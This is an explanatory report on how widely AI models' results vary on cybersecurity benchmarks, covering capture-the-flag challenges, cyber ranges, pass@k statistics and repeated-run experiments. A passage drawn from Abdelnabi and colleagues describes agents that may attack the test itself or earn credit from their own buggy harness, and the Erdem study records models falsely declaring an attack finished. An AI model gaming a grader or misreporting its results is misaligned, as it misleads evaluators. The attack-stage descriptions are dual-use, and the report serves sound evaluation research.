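# How widely AI models vary on adversarial security tasks, and what standard benchmarks miss

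## Background: security tasks for AI models and how they are scored

AI developers, government institutes and independent laboratories test how well language models find flaws in software, attack simulated computer networks and investigate intrusions. Policymakers and corporate security teams look to these tests to predict what a model can do in practice and whether it is safe to release. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes this need. The published result is often one percentage per model, averaged over many tasks. A task is one security problem, such as a program to inspect or a network to attack. The percentage may also be averaged over several runs, where each run is a complete attempt at a task, started afresh.

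### Flaws, attacks and repairs

A vulnerability is a weakness that could make a system do what it should not, whether someone uses it deliberately or triggers it by accident. NIST's *vulnerability* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists more than a dozen wordings of the definition from government documents, and the most common one covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. An exploit is the code, data or series of commands that takes advantage of the weakness. It typically gives an attacker unauthorised access, higher privileges or the ability to run code of their choosing, according to IEEE's *Exploit*, a reference page from the engineering association. A patch is a change to the software that corrects the problem, although NIST's *patching* entry also applies the word to changes that add features. NIST's *patch*,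 an older entry, describes a patch as the immediate remedy, which developers often replace with a better one in the next release.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a vulnerability, an exploit and a patch are related. A file server builds file paths from what users type, so a user can read files outside the shared folder. The careless path-building is the vulnerability, and a request that returns a private file is an exploit. The patch must correct every part of the server that builds paths this way, and it must keep downloads working because they are the server's purpose.

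Two public catalogues are widely used in this field. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a particular product. The October 2026 version of Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists 956 types of flaw.

### The kinds of work

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a guide to the field's benchmarks, divides offensive work into four successive steps. First, the model finds a vulnerability in a body of code. Second, it confirms the flaw with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and usually crashes the program. Third, it produces a working exploit that runs unauthorised code on the target. Fourth, it achieves an attacker's goal, such as copying out data. The guide notes that if only a finished exploit counts, a model that found and confirmed the flaw scores zero, the same as a model that never noticed it.

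The difficulty of each task depends on what information the testers give the model. In a zero-day setting, the model gets the code but is not told what is wrong with it, as if nobody had yet published the flaw. In a one-day setting, it gets a description of the flaw or the patch, as in the period when a fix exists but many systems still lack it.

Attacking a network means chaining such steps across several machines. The model has to learn what is on the network, break into one machine, steal passwords or other credentials there and use them to move to the next.

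Defensive tasks include patching, in which a model has to find and repair flaws without breaking the program. They also include investigating intrusions, in which the model reads system logs and other records to work out how the intruder got in, what they did and which machines need attention.

Offence is easier to score than defence. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" because a crash or a stolen secret is itself proof that the attack worked. A patch that stops one known exploit may leave close variants open, or may disable the feature altogether. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore score each repair as R = S × F, where S is 1 if the test exploits no longer work, F is 1 if the program's existing functions still pass their tests, and each is otherwise 0. Investigations have no such automatic proof, so graders must compare the model's account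 with what they know happened.

### Four test formats

Question-and-answer sets are the simplest format. CyberMetric, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about security and is scored by whether the model chooses the right option. These sets are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they measure a model's knowledge without testing its ability to act on it.

A capture-the-flag challenge is a puzzle built around deliberately vulnerable software. A secret string, called the flag, is hidden where only a successful attack should reach it. Cybench, the best-known set for AI models, has 40 such challenges from four competitions for human professionals. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve them. The model runs commands and reads their output in a sealed-off container, then submits a string. It scores 1 if the string matches the flag and 0 otherwise. Cybench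 also splits challenges into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, so that testers can give partial credit.

In reproduction tests, the model must trigger a flaw that someone has already found and fixed. CyberGym contains 1,507 such tests from 188 open-source projects. In its main mode, the model receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, which is about 390,000 lines on average. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one, because an input that crashes both has hit a different bug. CyberGym detects flaws using sanitizers, which are checks that developers compile into a program to force a crash whenever it misuses memory. As a result, it covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ code.

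Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step operation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Full success means completing all 32 steps, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports the average number completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same steps into nine milestones to measure progress. In MHBench, a set of 40 networks with 22 to 50 machines each, capturing a single critical asset counts as success, so success rates on different ranges are not directly comparable.

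AISI's testing followed a similar sequence from 2023 onwards, moving from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag challenges and then to ranges as the earlier tasks became too easy for models. Even the ranges have usually been easier to attack than real networks. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert.

### Four kinds of spread

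Spread means how far results differ, and the word says little until one adds what the results differ between.

- Between runs of one model: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 runs, AISI found.
- Between tasks: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts at the easy challenges of one commercial laboratory and solved none at the top level, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.
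- Between models: GPT-6 Astra solved a harder range in every completed run and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports.
- Between setups of the same test: Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 3 of MHBench's 40 networks with one scaffold and in 37 with another, *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* recounts.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its commands. Testers choose the scaffold and many other settings, which can differ between tests on the same benchmark. For instance, the version of Cybench in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) has 39 challenges instead of 40, allows three submissions per challenge, accepts any answer that contains the flag, and averages three runs. Another team could reasonably make each of these choices differently.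 *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which testers from the UK, the EU and Australia varied the settings on Cybench and a second benchmark to measure how much each setting changed the success rate.

In practice, the kinds of spread are hard to separate. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran eleven models in four different harnesses, and they say the scores reflect model and harness jointly. Chance also adds to the apparent spread between tasks, because a model that is equally likely to succeed at two tasks will often have different success rates on them after only a few runs.

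### Success once and success every time

Let p be a model's success rate on one task, the share of runs that would succeed if testers could repeat the task indefinitely. Testers estimate p by dividing the number of successes by the number of runs. If the runs are independent, meaning that no run affects another, testers can calculate two other measures from p.

A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is what remains:

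success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers often write this as pass@k. The chance that every run succeeds is p multiplied by itself k times:

success in all k attempts = p^k

For a single attempt both formulas give p. After that they separate quickly, as the figures for p = 0.3 show.

| Attempts (k) | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
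| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

The same model on the same task is thus almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only about one chance in 170,000 of succeeding in all ten. The gap remains even at p = 0.9, where the model succeeds in all ten attempts only about 35% of the time.

Which measure matters depends on who a failure harms. Success in at least one of k attempts suits an attacker who can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked. An organisation that relies on a model to examine every alert needs something closer to success in all k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced that measure for customer-service work, where a customer whose request fails gets no benefit from the runs that succeed. The two measures can rank models very differently. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least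 once in 20 attempts, the highest share of any model, but only 18% in all 20.

When a benchmark has many tasks, the order of calculation affects the result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) computes each measure for each task and then averages across tasks. Suppose a model always solves one task and never solves another. Its average success rate is 50%, and putting 0.5 into the first formula gives a 99.9% chance of success within ten attempts. The true average chance is 50%, because retrying doesn't help with the second task.

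Estimating reliability from only a few runs can introduce a smaller error. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten runs, and we want the chance that two attempts would both succeed. Squaring the observed 30% gives 9%, but counting the pairs among the ten runs gives 3 successful pairs out of 45, or 6.7%. Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring overstates reliability on average, while counting pairs is unbiased.

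### How sure a measured rate is

A 95% confidence interval is a range that shows how precisely researchers have measured something. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a new range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The range is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and for a success rate p from n runs it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

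Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, which gives a standard error of 14.5 percentage points and an interval from about 2% to 58%. The usual formula is rough for so few runs, and an exact calculation gives about 7% to 65%. Either way, the true success rate could be very low or well above one half. Thirty successes in a hundred runs would narrow the interval to roughly 21% to 39%. If all ten runs failed, the usual formula would break down and give an interval of zero width at 0%, while the exact method would still allow a true success rate of up to about 31%.

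More runs make a result more precise only up to a point, if the aim is to say how a model would do on tasks of a certain kind in general. In the framework of Milletarì and Kundu, the variance of a benchmark average (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between tasks + average variance from repeated runs) / number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for there being only 20 different tasks gave 7.3. With the larger error, a ten-point lead over a fixed target could easily be due to luck in the choice of tasks, though it would look secure with the smaller one.

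### Scoring a model that raises alarms

When a model classifies files as vulnerable or safe, or events as malicious or harmless, a single success rate does not show whether its mistakes are missed threats or false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable or malicious items that the model reports. The false positive rate is the share of safe or harmless items that it wrongly reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

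Unlike sensitivity and the false positive rate, precision depends heavily on how common real problems are. On a test with 1,000 vulnerable files and 1,000 safe ones, a model with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would make 900 correct reports and 50 false ones, for a precision of 95%. In a code base with 10 vulnerable files and 1,000 safe ones, the same model would make 9 correct reports and 50 false ones, and its precision would fall to 15%.

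## Why adversarial work produces a wide spread of results

Several features of security tasks should make results vary widely. Attacks consist of many linked steps, tests often count only complete success, and a small early choice can change the rest of a run. Whether a piece of code is safe depends on the program around it, and defenders change their systems in response to attacks. Experiments support parts of each explanation, but much of the evidence on long tasks comes from arithmetic, coding and office software.

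### Long chains of steps

Suppose an attack has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the attack is then p^n. The table shows this chance for 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones.

| Success per step | Whole attack, no retries | Whole attack, one retry per failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 98.7% |
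| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes the attack only about one time in five. If it notices each failure and can retry once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so success per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% and overall success rises to 92%. A scaffold that allows retries can therefore matter more than a better model, since 95% per step with a retry beats 99% without one.

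The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under this model, an agent has the same risk of failing for every minute that the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk predicts. Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task proceeds.

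Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that this conclusion does not follow from the data because the long tasks and the short ones are different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 20%. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is about 3%, even though no task has become easier.

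Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can overstate or understate success on the whole task, because real steps are not independent. Zhao gave the model Qwen3-8B a chain of 24 small calculations, and a chain of 48 that began with the same 24. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. In a later experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that accuracy per step falls as steps accumulate. In such cases, multiplying success rates from short tasks would overstate success on longer ones.

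*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it linked up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks on their own, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20 if successes are independent, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. The grader explains part of the gap, because it checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Successes were probably also correlated, because a model that handles the early parts of a system tends to handle the later parts too.

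In security, *VAST* (Zhen Wan, 2026) kept each flaw the same but added workflow steps that a model had to complete before reaching it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro exploited seven of nine flaws without the added steps and none with most of them in place. Nine tasks is a small sample, but a larger trial helps explain the drop. Three models succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts when they had only a basic description of the service, and in 76 of 90 when they also had a guide to the workflow. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out which steps the service required, and the formula p^n does not account for that.

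### All-or-nothing outcomes

When a task counts as solved only if every step succeeds, small differences in skill can produce large differences in scores. For a task with 32 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 93.1% to 99.7% raises the overall success rate from 10% to 90%. At lower skill levels, even large differences barely show in the scores. Models that succeed at 80% and 90% of steps would complete the task 0.08% and 3% of the time, and would be hard to tell apart in ten runs.

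The same rule increases the spread between runs. Suppose a model answers 32 separate questions, each with a 98% chance of being right. Its score on a run would typically differ from its average by about 2.5 percentage points. If the questions form a chain and only full completion counts, a model with the same skill on each question has a 52% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. Its score then typically differs from its average by about 50 points.

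A pass-or-fail score can leave out much of what a model did correctly. In the simple simulated worlds of *LUMINA* (2026), models sometimes took more than 60% of steps correctly but completed almost no tasks. Some ranges give partial credit for milestones, which recovers part of this information.

Requiring success in every attempt also widens the gap between models. The 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench* each solved between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts. When all five attempts had to succeed, the range was 42% to 86%. Longer chains of subtasks had a less clear effect. The gap in average success rates grew from 20 points on single subtasks to 29 on chains of 20 subtasks, but it did not grow on a scale that corrects for scores bunching near 100%.

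### Early choices that compound

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the output of commands the model has run. One different token can change which command the model runs, and the output of that command can change the model's plan.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early repeated runs of the same task diverge. They ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so in theory identical starts should give identical runs, but rounding differences and the way servers group requests still changed the output. Two runs of the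 model DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the 5th token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at zero. Across models, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, for example, Qwen3-32B was asked to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. Its output was identical for the first 93 tokens, but it then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. After the narrower search, it put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The broader search led it to study the surrounding code, and it succeeded.

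Two runs can differ in wording and still arrive at the same answer, so this example does not show that early differences usually decide the outcome. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Chance matters most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge further, but their experiment did not vary task length.

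Averaging also hides much of the variation. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 53% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 16% in all five, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. Yet the models' scores over all 500 tasks varied by only 2 to 6 points between runs, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancelled out. This cancelling doesn't happen on a cyber range, which is a single task.

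### Code whose safety depends on its surroundings

The same line of code can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a function in a machine-learning library that divides the size of an input by a requested number of pieces. The function crashes if another part of the program calls it with zero pieces, but this can't happen if every caller checks the number first. It is therefore impossible to tell from the function's code alone whether the program can crash this way.

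Two security researchers on the team reviewed 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. They confirmed 151 as real vulnerabilities, and judging each one required information from outside the function, usually what another function returns or what values callers can pass in. Many functions labelled safe would be vulnerable if another program called them differently.

A model that sees only the function has to guess about the rest of the program. Two runs can make different but reasonable guesses and give opposite answers, only one of which will match the dataset's label. High scores on such a test are also hard to interpret. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it performed comparably to the leading detection systems.

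The review shows that the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, although it did not measure how much of the variation between models or runs this causes. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that naively adding more code as context does not solve the problem. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with findings that state the conditions under which a function would be unsafe.

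### Opponents and ageing tests

Attack tools need constant updating because defenders learn to detect them. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) compare this to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, in which species must keep evolving to survive against rivals that are also evolving. They offer this partly as informed speculation, drawing on one author's 13 years as a professional tester.

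*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests persistence, the stage after a break-in when an intruder tries to keep access to a system. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 52 of 128 tasks with the systems' built-in defences off and on 17 with them on. Every agent's success rate fell by between 13 and 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Defences can therefore make results differ widely between test setups but only slightly between models.

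*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added an AI defender that could change the network during the attack. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the flags the attacker captured from all to none. Results also depended on which model defended. On a simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder ten times sooner but locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. Several of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics, and the experiments covered only a few networks.

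A fixed test doesn't adapt in this way, so the meaning of its scores changes over time. Developers patch the flaws it contains, and solutions appear online and enter later models' training data. A newer model may then score higher because it is more skilled or because it has seen the answers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that solve rates on one family of capture-the-flag tests rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months, but such a rise alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed. They predict that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because attackers and defenders improve together, though their experiments did not follow successive generations of models.

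### An agent that is both subject and tool

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that security tests have three weaknesses: an agent may attack the test itself, a fixed test goes stale, and the agent's behaviour during the test is uncertain. The paper accepts that other benchmarks have these problems but calls them "uniquely acute" in security. Security tests measure skill at finding unintended routes, so an agent good enough to pass may also be good enough to get the answer without solving the task. Security knowledge also dates quickly, because developers find and patch flaws all the time.

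Abdelnabi and colleagues' other reason is that the agent is both the subject of the test and its measuring instrument. A security agent writes programs to examine its target, and those programs can be flawed too. They illustrate this with a fictional benchmark called BrokenBench, which asks an agent to find known flaws in C programs. The agent writes a fuzzing harness, a program that feeds the target many unusual inputs to try to crash it. The harness contains a memory error and crashes. The agent attributes the crash to the target and reports a vulnerability, and the grader awards the point because it checks only for a crash. The agent can also miss a flaw because it accidentally repaired it while working.

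Mistakes in the agent's own code can add to the spread between runs, because each run may produce different code with different mistakes. A stricter grader can prevent some of the false credit. For example, CyberGym checks against the repaired version of the program, where a fault in the agent's own harness would normally cause a crash too. The article illustrates its argument with invented cases and does not measure how often agents interfere with their own results.

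### What is particular to security

The evidence suggests that long chains of steps, all-or-nothing outcomes and early choices affect any long task, not only security tasks. The clearest measurements of early divergence come from software repair, and those of chained steps come from arithmetic and business software. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found that scores in office work varied most between runs on complex tasks that involved several applications. These mechanisms explain why security results vary, but they give no reason to expect more variation than on other work of similar length and difficulty. Testing whether security results vary more would require running the same models on security and coding tasks matched for length and difficulty.

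Ordinary programming also depends on context, but context is harder to handle in security. A programmer can often check a feature against a list of expected uses, while a security reviewer has to consider any input an attacker could arrange, including inputs no normal user would send.

The opponent makes a clearer difference, because a failed attack can't always be retried. When a coding agent's change fails a test, the agent can usually undo it and try again. A failed attack may lock an account or crash a server, as Happe and Cito point out, and it may alert a defender. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success at each step of the 32-step chain, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack before the model can retry. Allowing one retry per step would then raise overall success from 19% to 43%, compared with 92% if the model could always retry. A small difference in how alert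 the defender is could change the result as much as a difference between models.

AISI's ranges have had no such opponent, so its results on them vary mainly for reasons that also apply to long tasks outside security.

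## Experiments that repeat the same attack many times

The most direct way to measure how much chance affects a model's results is to give it the same target repeatedly and change nothing else. Few researchers have done this at scale for attacks on computer systems. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server.

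### One server, 400 runs

The server ran three services with well-known weaknesses: a practice web shop with a database flaw, a remote-login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of passwords. A run was a full success if the model exploited all three. The scaffold presented the task to each model as an authorised test, listed the stages of the attack, and allowed up to 25 turns. It also prompted models to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long at one stage.

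| Model | All three services | Two | One | None | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 runs | 7 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 runs | 2 | 6 | 31 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 runs | 38 | 6 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 runs | 36 | 18 | 21 | 69 |

All four models are far weaker than those of late 2026. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Erdem's success rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The study is more useful for showing how repeated runs differ and what can go wrong when researchers measure them.

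Each model had a typical way of failing. Qwen stopped too soon. In 52 runs it declared the attack finished before exploiting every service, usually after exploiting only one or two, and in 20 more it gave up within three turns. GPT-4o-mini tended to keep going, and 23 of its runs reached the turn limit with at least one service unexploited, though it also declared success too early in 21 runs. Gemini gave up almost immediately in eight runs, after a first scan wrongly suggested that the server was offline, and ran out of turns in seven. A higher turn limit might have helped GPT-4o-mini but would have done little for Qwen.

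Erdem defined a strategy as the sequence of stages in a run. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini used 98 strategies in 100 runs, and no two of its 56 successful runs followed the same sequence. The count probably overstates how much the attacks differed, because a run that spends one extra turn on the same stage counts as a new strategy. Longer runs can also differ in more ways, and GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 turns. The first target was more predictable. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of runs, and Gemini started with the web shop in 90%.

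### An outage mistaken for refusals

Claude's failures had a different cause. Anthropic's servers were overloaded that night, and 91 of the scaffold's 1,135 calls to Claude returned an error. The scaffold logged each error as a refusal without retrying the call, and it ended the run if the error came on the third turn or later. These errors cut short 39 runs.

An earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude refused at random in 42% of runs. Erdem withdrew this claim after reading the logs, where every supposed refusal was the same server error message. The errors arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real replies took two to five seconds. Erdem found no genuine refusals from any of the four models. However, the study used only one prompt, which described the work as authorised, so it does not show how the models would respond to other requests.

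Of the 100 Claude runs, 58 had no server errors, and all 58 exploited all three services. The other 42 hit at least one error, and three of those recovered and exploited all three services. An exact 95% confidence interval for 58 successes in 58 runs is about 94% to 100%, so Claude would probably have ranked above Gemini without the outage. However, longer runs make more calls and so had more chances to hit an error, which means the outage may have removed some slow runs that would have failed anyway.

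Running more attempts that night would have made the 61% figure more precise, but not a more accurate measure of the model's ability. The outage also made the model appear to get worse over time. Claude exploited the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

Two settings also differed between models by accident or convenience. The scaffold left out the temperature setting for Claude, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the others ran at 0.3. Erdem therefore excludes Claude when comparing how varied the models' strategies were. The scaffold also kept only about the last five exchanges for the three commercial models, but kept the whole history for Qwen, which ran on a local machine.

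Qwen tried passwords from the file server on the login service in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49, but Claude and Gemini never did. Erdem suggests that a longer memory may explain this, but the study describes GPT-4o-mini as having the same shortened history as Claude and Gemini. The order of attack is a more likely explanation, because Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually opened the file server first and so already had the passwords when they reached the login service.

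### What a handful of runs can miss

Most studies of AI attackers use far fewer runs. Erdem says one to ten runs per model is usual, citing *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a survey of 19 papers.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 56%, the rate Erdem measured for GPT-4o-mini. Ten runs would give three or fewer successes, or eight or more, about one time in five. Comparing models on single runs is even less reliable. If GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had true rates of 56% and 85% and each ran once, Gemini would come out ahead only 37% of the time. They would tie 54% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini would come out ahead 8% of the time.

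Small samples can easily miss rare successes. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code and ran the same prompt 100 times. Eight runs identified a vulnerability, according to Happe and Cito's paper on penetration testing. At that 8% success rate, ten runs would all miss it 43% of the time, and a tester might conclude that the model could not find it.

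### Repeated searches for flaws

A model that searches code for flaws can report a similar number on each run but different flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes running the same scan ten times on Pillow, a Python image library, with each scan reporting between 125 and 147 findings. On average, three scans together found 76% of everything the ten scans found, and five found 86%.

Findings were more likely to reappear when several of the model's judgments within a scan supported them. Such findings appeared in all ten scans 73% of the time, compared with 16% for findings that only one judgment supported.

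*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) shows a similar divide in JavaScript code. The researchers ran five identical scans with each model setup and compared the results with those of Snyk's scanner. Of the flaws that both a model and the scanner reported, 85% appeared in all five scans. Of those that a model reported but the scanner did not, only 14% appeared in all five, and about half appeared just once. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference, and a flaw that only a model reported may still be real.

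The confirmed flaws that a model finds also vary between runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs per model on a real application, counting only findings that passed a review. Between 35% and 83% of the flaws a model found in either run were found in both. For GPT-5.5, the same change to the test setup appeared to result in 17 fewer confirmed flaws in one run and five more in the other. A single-run study could therefore have concluded that the change helped or that it hurt. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise found that no model gave the same results in all three repeats of a test, although Gemini came close.

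### Luck in a run and difficulty of a task

A model may fail a task because one run went badly or because the task is too hard for it. Retrying helps in the first case but does little in the second. Testers can tell the two apart by giving a model several attempts at each of many tasks.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) provides such data with SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering in which a model must work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled the programs in different ways, with and without protection against analysis, to make 262 tasks. A model solves a task only if it achieves all six of the task's goals. In one part of the study, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted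 every task four times, with no cyber safeguards and no budget limit.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the second figure should have been much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.559)^4 = 96.2%

About 10 tasks would then have remained unsolved after four attempts, but 82 did. Sol's failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, and the breakdown by type of program shows which ones. The table averages Spence and colleagues' results across programming languages and leaves out firmware, which has only six tasks.

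| Type of program | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four | Expected within four if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 94% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| File compressors | 94% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Malware | 20% | 48% | 60% |
| Games | 13% | 25% | 41% |

Games and malware account for 81 of the 82 tasks that Sol never solved. Difficulty also varied within these two types, since the share of tasks solved within four attempts was well below what would be expected if tasks of the same type were equally hard.

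Scores were lower in a more restricted test, but the order of difficulty across task types was the same. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) gives results for one attempt per task, with safeguards on and limits on steps and time. Sol solved 66% of the protocol tasks, 44% of the compressor tasks, 8% of the malware tasks and none of the games.

GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with the formula's prediction of 99.98% within four. Both four-attempt figures are so near the maximum that comparing them shows little about whether luck explains nearly all of the model's failures. The number of successes on each task is more informative.

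| Successes in four attempts | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 157 |
| 3 | 33 | 86 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.05 |

Astra solved more tasks in all four attempts, and more tasks only once or never, than would be expected if every task were equally hard for it. Some tasks were clearly harder for it than others, but it failed all four attempts on only two. Only 6% of its failed attempts were on tasks that it never solved, compared with 71% of Sol's, so retrying was a much more effective remedy for Astra's failures than for Sol's.

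How hard a task is also depends on the model. On the 16 game tasks written in the Rust programming language, Astra succeeded in 36% of attempts and solved 15 tasks at least once, as one would expect if it had about the same chance on each. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 failed all 64 of its attempts at the same tasks.

A model may also fail repeatedly because it misunderstands what the test requires. In the malware tasks, the model must write a tool that removes the malware's effects without damaging the user's files. When the testers added one sentence explaining how they would grade the cleanup, the share of all tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in one attempt rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

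One high-effort attempt can solve more tasks than several low-effort ones. At its lowest effort setting, Astra solved 67% of tasks within four attempts, using about 83,000 output tokens per task. At its highest setting, it solved 88% in one attempt, using about 70,000. A real user would also have to work out which of the four answers was right. In the experiment, a private grader did this, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could.

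Results on repairing code show the same clustering. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each model four attempts at each of 250 CWE-bench tasks, which involved finding and fixing flaws. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 64.2%. If the tasks were equally hard, it would have passed all four attempts on about 42 tasks and failed all four on about four. It actually passed all four on 138 and failed all four on 68. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar average, 67.1%, but was less consistent. It passed all four attempts on 132 tasks and had mixed results on 66, compared with Astra's 44. Opus gained more from retries, solving 79% of tasks at least once, against Astra's 73%.

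Some of these repeated failures may come from safety filters rather than a lack of skill. CWE-bench counts an attempt as failed if the model's provider declines the request, so a task that a filter always blocks would look too hard for the model.

### From one target to others

Repeating an attack measures how reliably a model succeeds against that target, but no number of runs gives an estimate for a different target. If a tester had run GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times on a typical SRE-Bench protocol task, the success rate would have been around 94%, with a narrow confidence interval. On a typical game task, it would have been about 13%, with an equally narrow interval.

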